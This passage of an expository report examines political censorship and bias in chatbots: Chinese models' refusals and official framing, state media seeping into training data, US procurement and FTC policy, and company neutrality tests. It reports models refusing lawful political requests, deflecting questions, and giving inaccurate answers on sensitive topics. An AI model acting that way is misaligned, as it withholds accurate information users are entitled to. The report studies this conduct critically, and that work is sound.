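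This kind of gap also appears outside China. Arbabi and Kerschbaum found that Meta's public chatbot gave unusual answers to questions about Meta, while the same model, Llama 4, did not when run from its published weights.

But some restrictions remain in R1's weights. *R1dacted* (2025) studied the censorship that persists when people run the model themselves, and collected 10,030 prompts that trigger it. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model can resemble its rivals on a typical question and still refuse many questions selected to trigger censorship. Other developers have since changed R1's behaviour without retraining it from scratch, so the trained restrictions are not permanent either.

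Restrictions can also spread to other companies' models. Arbabi and Kerschbaum fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers from DeepSeek's service, mixed in different proportions with answers from Anthropic's Claude. After a single pass through the data, Llama began to give unusual answers on Chinese subjects, and the effect grew with DeepSeek's share. A foreign company that trained on such answers could unintentionally train the restrictions of DeepSeek's service into its own model.

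### Refusals and official answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations per model. The questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports and the subjects of blocked Wikipedia pages. When prompted in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2025, and the other seven models from 2023.

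Ranking models by refusals alone would be misleading, because models can also withhold information by giving inaccurate answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Baichuan refused far more often than DeepSeek but gave fewer completely inaccurate responses (8%).

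The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that Chinese models prompted in Chinese more often deflected a request instead of openly refusing it. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) asked models to judge moral scenarios, and DeepSeek's judgments differed most from those of Western models on Mandarin scenarios about governance and corruption. That comparison was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence.

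Chinese companies' models also differ considerably from each other. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty. MiniMax M2 scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese and 6 in English, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both languages. R1's written reasoning included "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". The older DeepSeek Chat scored 5 in Chinese. The test had only ten questions per language, so small differences mean little.

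*R1dacted* also found that DeepSeek-V3, which the company used in training R1, censored only about 13% of the prompts that R1 censored. This comparison exaggerates the gap between the models, because the researchers chose the prompts based on R1's behaviour and could have missed subjects that only V3 refuses.

More recent models show the same variety. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with information operations, so a refusal may reflect ordinary caution about propaganda. To separate that caution from political censorship, it compares how often models comply when the claims are harmless and when they are critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests and 18% of the critical ones. Compliance fell by 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64 for Kimi K3, but by less than 10 for ten of the nineteen models tested. Moonshot, which makes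 Kimi, blocked 55 of the 200 critical requests before they reached the model, so training can't account for all of Kimi K3's drop.

### Speech, assembly and religion

Liu and colleagues tested personal freedom more directly. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity on 18 topics. Some involved only expressing an opinion, such as writing a statement criticising a policy, while others involved organising people, such as running a petition campaign. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

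The table shows how often four Chinese models refused the 72 requests in each of the first two settings.

| Model | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 84.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 70.8% | 12.5% |

The models treated invented places much like foreign ones, so the mention of China makes the difference. General caution can't explain the gap, because each model received otherwise identical requests. This is stronger evidence than the study's comparison between countries, which found that the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and other models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other requests. That result was not statistically significant (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

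The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it opposed the government. The models refused to help with organising more often than with expressing an opinion, even when the planned activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, in which censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could lead people to gather.

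The models restricted assembly most, but they also refused some requests that only expressed criticism. They could tell criticism from organising when asked to classify the requests, so the broad refusals don't come from an inability to recognise the difference.

There is less evidence on religion. Pan and Xu included questions about ethnic minorities but give no separate figure for religion. The standard lists discrimination based on belief as a risk and says models should answer questions about China's beliefs and ethnic groups, but it also lists separatism and threats to national unity as risks. A company could therefore put a question about the religious rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in either the bank of questions to answer or the bank of questions to refuse, and refusing would be the cautious choice.

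Chinese models seem more willing to answer questions on economic and welfare policy. Pan and Xu found much smaller differences between Chinese and American models on 30 less sensitive topics, such as regulations that the government openly discusses. The case study in *DeepSeek for healthcare* comes closest to a test on welfare. Asked about the government's past failings in public health, DeepSeek replied that it was important to focus on "positive achievements and continuous improvements". It didn't refuse, but its reply said little about the failings. These findings suggest that the state's influence appears mainly as refusal on political freedom and as official framing on welfare, though nobody has compared the two topics with matched questions.

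### The state's reasons and the companies' choices

The government presents the rules as ordinary regulation of a new technology. Article 1, in Digital Policy Alert's translation of the *Interim Measures*, lists its aims as the healthy development of AI, national security, the public interest and citizens' rights, and Article 3 gives development and security equal attention. This account has some merit, since most of the 31 risks concern matters that many democracies also regulate, and the limit on unnecessary refusals gives companies a reason to keep their chatbots useful. The government has also published its pass marks, while xAI's instructions to raters became public only through a news investigation.

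But the rules also treat harm to the national image as a safety risk, alongside terrorism. Accurate criticism can harm a government's image, so a model can fail the test by giving a truthful answer.

The law doesn't explain everything about the models' behaviour. Pan and Xu consider whether Chinese users' preferences, the companies' budgets or the available training data could account for the refusals. The smaller gap on less sensitive topics suggests that these factors aren't enough to explain the refusals, but they may still contribute. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, came out before the rules took effect. This timing is consistent with an effect of regulation, but ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain the difference. The role of regulation is just as uncertain in the comparison across countries by Buyl and colleagues and in the shift towards China in Qwen's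 post-training.

Models from companies under the same law differ in what they refuse, which suggests that the companies' own choices matter a good deal. Doubao refused 61% of political requests set in foreign democracies, while the other three models refused about 12%. ByteDance seems to have made Doubao cautious about political organising anywhere, which the national standard doesn't obviously require.

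Companies also have a commercial reason to refuse too often. Liu and colleagues point out that a company risks punishment if its model produces prohibited content, but loses less from an unnecessary refusal. The 5% limit on such refusals is a weak check because the company chooses the test questions. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. DeepSeek also gave unusual answers about censorship by Meta, although those questions had nothing to do with China.

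The *Interim Measures* apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company could train a less restricted model for foreign customers. Using the same model for everyone is probably cheaper and safer for the company's relations with the regulator. If it does so, foreign users get restrictions that the law doesn't require for them.

### State media in training data

The Chinese government can also influence models made by companies it doesn't regulate, because those companies train on text from the web, which includes state media. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched for state-written and state-selected news in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training texts. They found substantial overlap in more than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times as many as came from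 Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, because other sites had copied or quoted the text, so blocking those sites would remove only a small share of these documents. Meanwhile, censorship removes accounts of events such as protests from the Chinese web before any AI company can collect them.

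Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, which had little Chinese training data, extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese government, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to that government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country.

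Commercial models show signs of the same influence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models completed 3% to 10% of a set of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, which suggests that the text was in their training data. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English. Human judges, who read both answers in the same language, found the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that didn't concern China, the figure was about 50%.

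The difference between languages could also arise because people who write in Chinese tend to view China more favourably, whether or not the state influences them. The Llama experiment makes state media a plausible cause, but it can't show how much state media affects a commercial model whose training data is secret. A further test covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, but it suggests the effect isn't limited to China.

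Other governments' material is reaching training data too. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use. The researchers think the network's operators almost certainly intend to influence language models. Waight and colleagues, by contrast, believe the influence they measured has so far been unintentional.

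Developers can filter training data, but this requires political judgments. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a model for European languages removed Russian state propaganda and filtered Russian-language texts on certain subjects more strictly. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on these subjects, so Russian-language texts about them don't reflect a freely formed consensus. Chinese companies also filter their training data for political content, but they use the state's list of risks to decide what to remove.

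## United States government pressure on chatbot answers

China's rules require companies to test a public chatbot and register it before release. The United States has no comparable federal system, and the First Amendment restricts the government's power over private speech. Since July 2025, Donald Trump's administration has instead tried to influence chatbots through its purchases and consumer protection law. Both methods give companies reasons to change their training objectives, though neither sets those objectives.

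### What federal agencies may buy

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty when good evidence is missing or conflicting.
- Ideological neutrality: the model does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them.

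The second principle covers any ideology, but DEI is the only one the order names. The order defines DEI to include distorting facts about race or sex and using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The two principles could therefore conflict. If a user asks why employers reject some applicants more often than others, a chatbot might break the second principle by mentioning unconscious bias, or break the first by leaving out relevant research.

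The order's examples of bias also come from one side of politics. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

The word "intentionally" narrows the second principle considerably. If a model leans left because of its web text or its raters' opinions, the developer may not have intended it. But a developer who cancelled that lean by raising the reward for conservative arguments, using the method of Gaebler and colleagues, would be making a deliberate partisan judgment. The order would then require the developer to make that judgment easy for users to find.

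Agencies enforce the principles through contracts. If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the company the cost of removing the model. The order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private companies' models work for other customers. But at the signing, Trump urged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

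### What vendors have to disclose

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending and purchasing, explained how agencies should apply the order. The guidance from its director, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the second principle without the words "such as DEI". Every vendor has to supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guides for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles.

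An agency can ask for more, especially if the public will use the chatbot. It may request:

- steps in pre-training or post-training that affect factual accuracy
- system prompts, particularly instructions for questions on which the evidence is contradictory or open to interpretation
- the kinds of answers that filters block
- the results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of opposed political prompts
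- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government.

The last item would cover China's rules on core socialist values, and also the laws of American states.

Unlike the Chinese standard, the guidance sets no pass mark and prescribes no test questions. The order directed the budget office to avoid demanding model weights where practicable and to let companies comply in different ways. The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow it there too. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff in May that agencies must enforce both principles.

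A company could meet these requirements without retraining its model, by disclosing its existing system prompt or writing a separate one for government customers. But a company that has to report the results of paired-prompt tests has a reason to train for better results. If it then sells the same model to everyone, the federal purchasing rule will have changed the answers private users receive.

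Complaints from agency staff could also push training in one political direction. Agencies must give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles, and the guidance tells agencies to make compliance a condition of payment. If staff mostly report answers that sound progressive, companies will hear little about the opposite error, a weakness that Musk's corrections of Grok shared.

The government has a good case for requiring nonpartisan answers from the chatbots it buys. Someone who asks a federal chatbot about veterans' benefits should not receive partisan advice, and a private customer could also refuse to pay for a slanted product. Even three critics of the administration's approach to chatbot regulation, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), accept that the order may well be lawful for models the government buys. They object to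 extending the same policy to everyone else.

### How the Federal Trade Commission defines deception

On the day the budget office issued its guidance, Trump signed a second order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which reaches beyond federal purchases. The Senate had already rejected, by 99 votes to 1, an attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws. It also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

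The FTC published its proposed answer on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late, after a 2–0 vote. FTC (2026) announced it as a response to concerns that companies manipulate their systems against consumers' reasonable expectations of accuracy. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies have led customers to believe that their systems try to give the best answer the technology allows.
2. Customers reasonably rely on this.
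3. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids claims and omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions.
4. A company that deliberately steers answers towards another goal, without telling users, therefore deceives them.
5. The company can avoid deception by disclosing the goal clearly enough to change what users expect.
6. Obeying a state law is no defence, and a state law that requires deception gives way to the FTC Act.

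For the second step, the FTC claims that more than 90% of the time, users accept answers without checking them, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation of AI* (2026). This shows at most that users trust the answers. They may trust an answer about a train timetable or a recipe without having any view on whether the chatbot is politically neutral.

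The fourth step covers deliberate choices and excludes hallucinations, which come from technical limits. The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to correct what its developers regard as "historical injustices" in a factual answer. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) adds that the goals include avoiding controversial topics and limiting legal risk. Much ordinary post-training would fit that description, since companies routinely train models to decline certain questions.

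The FTC is also concerned about chatbot answers being changed in response to political or public pressure, according to Inside Privacy (2026). By that reasoning, a company that secretly shifted its chatbot's answers to the right to please the White House could also be deceiving its users.

Companies could address the FTC's concern through disclosure. The FTC wants a notice that dispels the idea that the system is "designed to give the best answer possible", and it doubts that a single notice later hidden in fine print would be enough. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the more a company's goal departs from what users expect, the more visible and persistent the notice must be. Few companies would want to tell customers repeatedly that their chatbot isn't designed to give the best answer.

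In *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), the law firm Steptoe suggests that companies check whether their public claims about accuracy match the goals their models are designed to optimise. A company that finds a mismatch could rewrite its advertising. It could also change the training objective, for example by removing principles about fairness from a constitution or a codebook for raters, and this could easily be the more attractive option.

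### Colorado and state law

Colorado's AI law is the FTC's main example for the sixth step. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and it ranks few women near the top. The FTC is concerned that the company might suppress an accurate ranking to avoid liability for discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. If the software was trained on years of unfair hiring decisions, it may underrate women who would do the job well, and correcting that would make the rankings more accurate.

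Removing past managers' prejudice from the software's predictions makes it less accurate at predicting whom those managers would have hired, but probably more accurate at predicting who would perform well. It is unclear which of these the FTC means by "accuracy."

Colorado's law also has little to do with political answers. The state replaced its original statute in May 2026, and the new version takes effect in January 2027. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation describe it as covering systems that materially influence decisions in fields such as employment, housing and lending. Developers must supply documentation, and companies that use the systems must notify the people affected. A chatbot expressing a position on abortion would normally fall outside these rules.

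Moriarty, a lawyer who advised a former head of the FTC, thinks the argument for overriding state law is weak even on the FTC's own terms. Federal law can displace a state law when nobody can obey both. But a company could comply with both by changing its model to satisfy Colorado's law and telling users about the change. The FTC's remaining argument is that Colorado's law obstructs the purposes of Congress. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, called the doctrine behind this argument "incoherent" when he represented Virginia.

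The FTC's only precedent on this point was a Supreme Court case about a Michigan law on gas pipelines. Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate gas rates, so the conflict between state and federal law was fairly clear. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that the FTC has no comparable authority over AI.

The FTC's wording is cautious too. The agency writes that state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts" with federal regulation, which is true of any state law. Moriarty notes that the statement does not identify a Colorado requirement that conflicts with the FTC Act.

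### What companies have promised

The FTC's argument depends on the idea that there is an unaltered, accurate model that ideology then corrupts. The three groups begin their joint comment by disputing this idea. Nobody can turn a base model into an assistant without deciding which answers are better. The groups argue that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, but that "accuracy" makes no sense as a description of a chatbot's behaviour as a whole.

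This is a good objection to any demand that companies return to a neutral original, but a company can still lie about what it trained a model to do. If xAI advertised Grok as neutral while telling its raters to favour one party, that would be deceptive even though no model is perfectly neutral. The groups accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company secretly designs a product to do something other than what it advertises.

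The groups doubt that companies have all made the same general promise. In its own footnotes, the FTC quotes an advertisement for Grok as a "truth-seeking" companion and one for Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Customers who compare the two might reasonably expect different behaviour. The groups also object that the FTC cites no survey or consumer complaints to show what people expect.

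America First Legal, a conservative organisation founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, argues the opposite. It says customers who buy a product advertised as useful and reliable would not expect it to treat liberal values as neutral facts, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since most people don't read a company's constitution before asking its chatbot a question. But the R Street Institute, also on the right, replied that most chatbots already carry disclosures, so the FTC would struggle to prove deception.

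Moriarty sees another problem with relying on promises that companies never expressly made. In its *International Harvester* decision, the FTC refused to treat a mere failure to mention a danger as deception, because almost any sale could then become deceptive. The new statement could broaden the definition of deception in the same way. If offering any chatbot implies a promise of political neutrality, it may also imply a promise to protect users' data or to recommend products without favouring advertisers. A future FTC could use the theory against companies on any of these grounds.

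### Consumer protection or censorship

Moriarty and the three groups disagree about how much of a chatbot's speech the FTC could regulate. He reads the legal analysis as covering only the claims a company makes about its model, which would let the company make its chatbot as left-wing as it likes, provided it doesn't promise neutrality. The groups think the FTC would become the judge of which answers are accurate enough.

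The FTC presumes that companies have promised neutrality, so a company with a left-leaning chatbot would need a prominent notice even if it had never mentioned politics. To show that a company had broken the presumed promise, the FTC would probably have to examine both its training documents and the chatbot's answers. Someone at the agency would then have to decide which answers were slanted.

The groups compare this to regulating newspapers. Newspapers also claim to report the truth, and readers rely on them, but few people would let a federal agency order a newspaper to change its editorial policy or print a notice admitting its ideology. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court held that the government may not "un-bias" private expression to achieve what it considers the right balance. The groups argue that choosing what a model learns and how it answers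 involves the same kind of editorial judgment.

Defenders of consumer protection can reply that a chatbot has no byline or editorial page, so people may mistake its opinions for neutral information. Disclosure would help. The three groups support factual disclosures, such as training sources and existing system prompts, and cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants favoured some openness about system prompts. They object to making a company announce that it put ideology ahead of accuracy, because that forces it to adopt the government's description of a disputed matter.

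The two kinds of disclosure would have different effects on training. Publishing an existing system prompt takes little effort and lets users judge for themselves. Requiring a company to confess bias would punish it for having certain goals, and it could avoid this only by changing those goals or persuading the FTC that they were neutral.

The statement could influence companies even if courts would reject it. A policy statement is not a binding rule, and in 2010 a federal court overturned the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to enforce a similar internet policy against Comcast. But an investigation is expensive, and the FTC admits that the line around bias "may be difficult to draw". The three groups say this invites "jawboning", in which officials threaten action to obtain changes they could not lawfully order.

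They also expect the FTC to enforce the policy selectively. CyberScoop counts more than half a dozen mentions of Anthropic in the statement's footnotes, many of them as examples of ideological bias. The only reference to Grok is to its advertisement, although Musk has openly intervened in its answers. Soon after Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, the Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract. In February 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered agencies to stop using its products.

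This contrast is stronger evidence of favouritism than of pressure over political answers. Trump's dispute with Anthropic was about the company's limits on military use of its models, and he might have punished it even if Claude's answers had been politically neutral. The footnotes are more relevant to chatbot answers because they show which companies the FTC had in mind when it wrote about ideology.

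The groups also suggest that an FTC inquiry into "censorship" on social media pushed Meta to relax its rules on insults. The inquiry can't have caused the original change, because Meta announced its new rules in January 2025 and the FTC opened the inquiry in February. Earlier threats from Trump and his allies may have influenced Meta.

The FTC received more than 300 comments on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) by the 31 July deadline. Most were critical, including those from the libertarian Cato Institute. Two members of Congress, one from each party, asked the FTC to protect companies' efforts to prevent discrimination. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early October.

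### The government's own chatbot

On 29 September 2026, Trump launched a chatbot on America.gov to help people find federal information and services. It soon contradicted him, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). When a user asked whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election, the chatbot answered that federal assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. It also said that Joe Biden had won, and Democratic politicians shared the answer online.

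The next day, the chatbot answered the question about fraud with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." It still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, citing official price data. The White House told reporters that the site would "continue to be updated" to give people accurate information. It did not immediately say whether anyone had changed the chatbot's instructions.

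The cause is unknown. An edited system prompt or a new filter is the most likely explanation, because retraining a model overnight to avoid one subject would be unusual. The refusal also sounds like a standing instruction. Even if someone did add such an instruction, the reason could have been an order from the White House, a contractor's caution before the November midterm elections, or an official's decision that a service website should avoid politics.

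The difference could also be due to chance, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. If this one refused half the time on both days, it would answer on the first day and refuse on the second one time in four. If it were asked twenty times each day, and answered every time on the first day and refused every time on the second, chance would be a poor explanation. The chatbot's instructions from both days and a record of who changed them would be much stronger evidence.

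The refusal doesn't fit well with the government's own principles. Whether federal assessments found widespread fraud is a factual question, and under the July 2025 order, models that agencies buy should answer factual questions truthfully. The refusal withheld an answer that the chatbot had given correctly the day before, though it wasn't itself false. It resembles the Chinese models' refusals on sensitive events, although blocking one question is much more limited than a system of compulsory political tests.

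### Whether commercial models have moved

Meta made the clearest public statement of a political change when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It said leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics because of the text available on the internet. In Meta's tests, Llama 4 refused under 2% of questions on such topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. It also gave answers with a strong political lean about half as often as Llama 3.3, a rate Meta described as comparable to Grok's.

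Meta clearly wanted the model to lean less politically, but its reasons are less clear. It released the model three months before the order on federal purchasing, so that order can't be the reason. But Trump had already called for AI free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" in another order in January 2025. Meta may have been responding to that, anticipating stricter rules, or trying to attract conservative users. Its managers may also have thought the old answers were unfair.

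Meta's figures come from its own tests, but in Khetan and Khetan's role-play scenarios, Llama leaned further left than any other model. Both results can be true, because a model can refuse fewer requests and still favour liberal positions when it plays a character who has to act.

A shift to the right does not by itself show political pressure. *"Turning right"?* (2025) ran more than 3,000 Political Compass Tests on successive versions of ChatGPT. Newer versions scored further to the right, although all remained in the libertarian-left part of the chart. OpenAI released these versions before Trump returned to office. Changes in training methods, safety rules or the balance of training data could move a model's score without any government asking for it. Some of the shift may even reflect a different way of responding to the questionnaire, since GPT-3.5's score moved considerably when researchers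 changed a single verb.

More recent results suggest that federal pressure has not produced a general move to the right. More than a year after the purchasing order, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats almost every time in Convovo's midterm test. But the test covered only one version, so the model could have moved right and still favoured Democrats. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found changes in its behaviour, but Musk's wishes explain those changes at least as well as federal pressure does.

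Separating pressure from ordinary updates would require tests that began before the pressure. Researchers would ask dated versions of each model the same questions many times, with the same settings and no hidden system prompt. They would include subjects the government had complained about, such as DEI, and subjects it had not, such as the minimum wage. They would also test companies that don't sell to the US government. A rough estimate of the effect would then be

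effect = (T₁ − U₁) − (T₂ − U₂)

T is the average move to the right on the targeted subjects, and U is the move on the untargeted ones. The number 1 marks companies that sell to the government, and 2 marks the others.

If the first group's models moved right by 0.6 points on targeted subjects and 0.4 on other subjects, while the second group's moved right by 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate would be (0.6 − 0.4) − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.1. A researcher using a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole 0.6 to government pressure.

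This calculation assumes that, without the pressure, the difference between targeted and untargeted subjects would have changed by the same amount in both groups. It would underestimate the effect if foreign companies trained their models on answers from American ones, because the pressure would then affect the comparison group too. It would also miss changes that companies made before the first test because they expected new rules, and it could miss changes that a company made on every subject at once to avoid looking partisan.

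Documents could fill some of these gaps. If they showed that a company rewrote its raters' codebook shortly after a White House complaint, and that its staff cited the complaint as the reason, researchers would need far less statistical evidence. The federal guidance allows agencies to ask vendors about post-training, system prompts and bias tests, so some of the relevant records may already be in government files, though the guidance doesn't require agencies to publish them.

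## Companies that train for neutrality, and independent tests of the result

A company that trains a chatbot to be neutral has to decide which questions are open to dispute, whose views belong in the answer, and what makes an answer fair to those views. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a definition of neutrality and a test for it, and their models do fairly well by their own measures. But when The Washington Post asked newer models from both companies short political questions in June 2026, many of the answers gave only left-leaning arguments.

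### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, with the user in control. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults the model should avoid: presenting political opinions as its own, covering one side where several legitimate views exist, amplifying a user's slant, dismissing a user's view, and refusing a political question without good reason. ChatGPT can still present one side's case when a user asks for it. Users can also adjust its tone, but according to OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design*, these controls "don't change the facts".

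Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a different aim, even-handedness, which means treating opposed views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, to present several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus, and to make the best case for most viewpoints in terms their supporters would recognise.

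Anthropic instructs Claude to be politically neutral in its system prompt and also trains it to be. In training, it rewards answers that better match a set of character traits written in the first person. According to these traits, Claude answers so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, discusses subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides, and does not see it as its place to push people to challenge their views. Business customers who build on Claude can set other rules.

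Anthropic has trained models on such traits since early 2024, so the federal neutrality rules of July 2025 can't be the original reason for them. The rules may help explain why Anthropic publicized its neutrality. Fortune (2025) noted that it did so while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

Neither company's definition makes personal freedom a criterion for a good answer. One of the traits Anthropic wants in Claude includes letting people choose freely on political questions, but this concerns how Claude treats its users, not which laws it should favour. If a user asks whether the state should ban cannabis, both companies want the model to explain the case on each side. If hardly anyone still wanted a ban, the model could say that adults should be free to decide. A neutral model's support for a freedom therefore depends on how many people currently oppose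 it.

### How the companies test themselves

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts, with five versions for each of 100 topics. In the neutral prompt about the Mexican border, the user asks about security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative version, the user claims that the country is being invaded, and in the charged liberal version, the user calls border policy racist. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for the five faults and gave each a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

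OpenAI found little bias on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts increased bias more than charged conservative ones did. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political responses were biased. The company wrote the standard, trained the models and used one of them as the grader, so outsiders have good reason to want other tests.

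Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair presents two opposed perspectives and asks for help with a task such as writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story or summarizing the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness. The grader separately recorded whether replies acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

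Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the first four as roughly equal. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its replies, though a user who requests a persuasive essay would normally want it to leave out the other side.

The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI and Google. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their companies' system prompts but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness.

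To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same replies. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and recognised 19.2% of far-left content but 2.0% of far-right content. Labelling news is a different task from comparing two essays, but these errors are large enough to justify human checks.

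The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether such a reply counts as unequal treatment.

### The Washington Post's short questions

The Washington Post asked each model more than two dozen political questions, with personalisation turned off and answers limited to 30 words, according to *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026) in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the share of answers in each category, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots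 still lean left on political questions* names the models.

The table sets them beside the results of Anthropic's test, which used earlier models from the same companies.

| Model in the Post's test | Left only | Right only | Both sides | Company's even-handedness score in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
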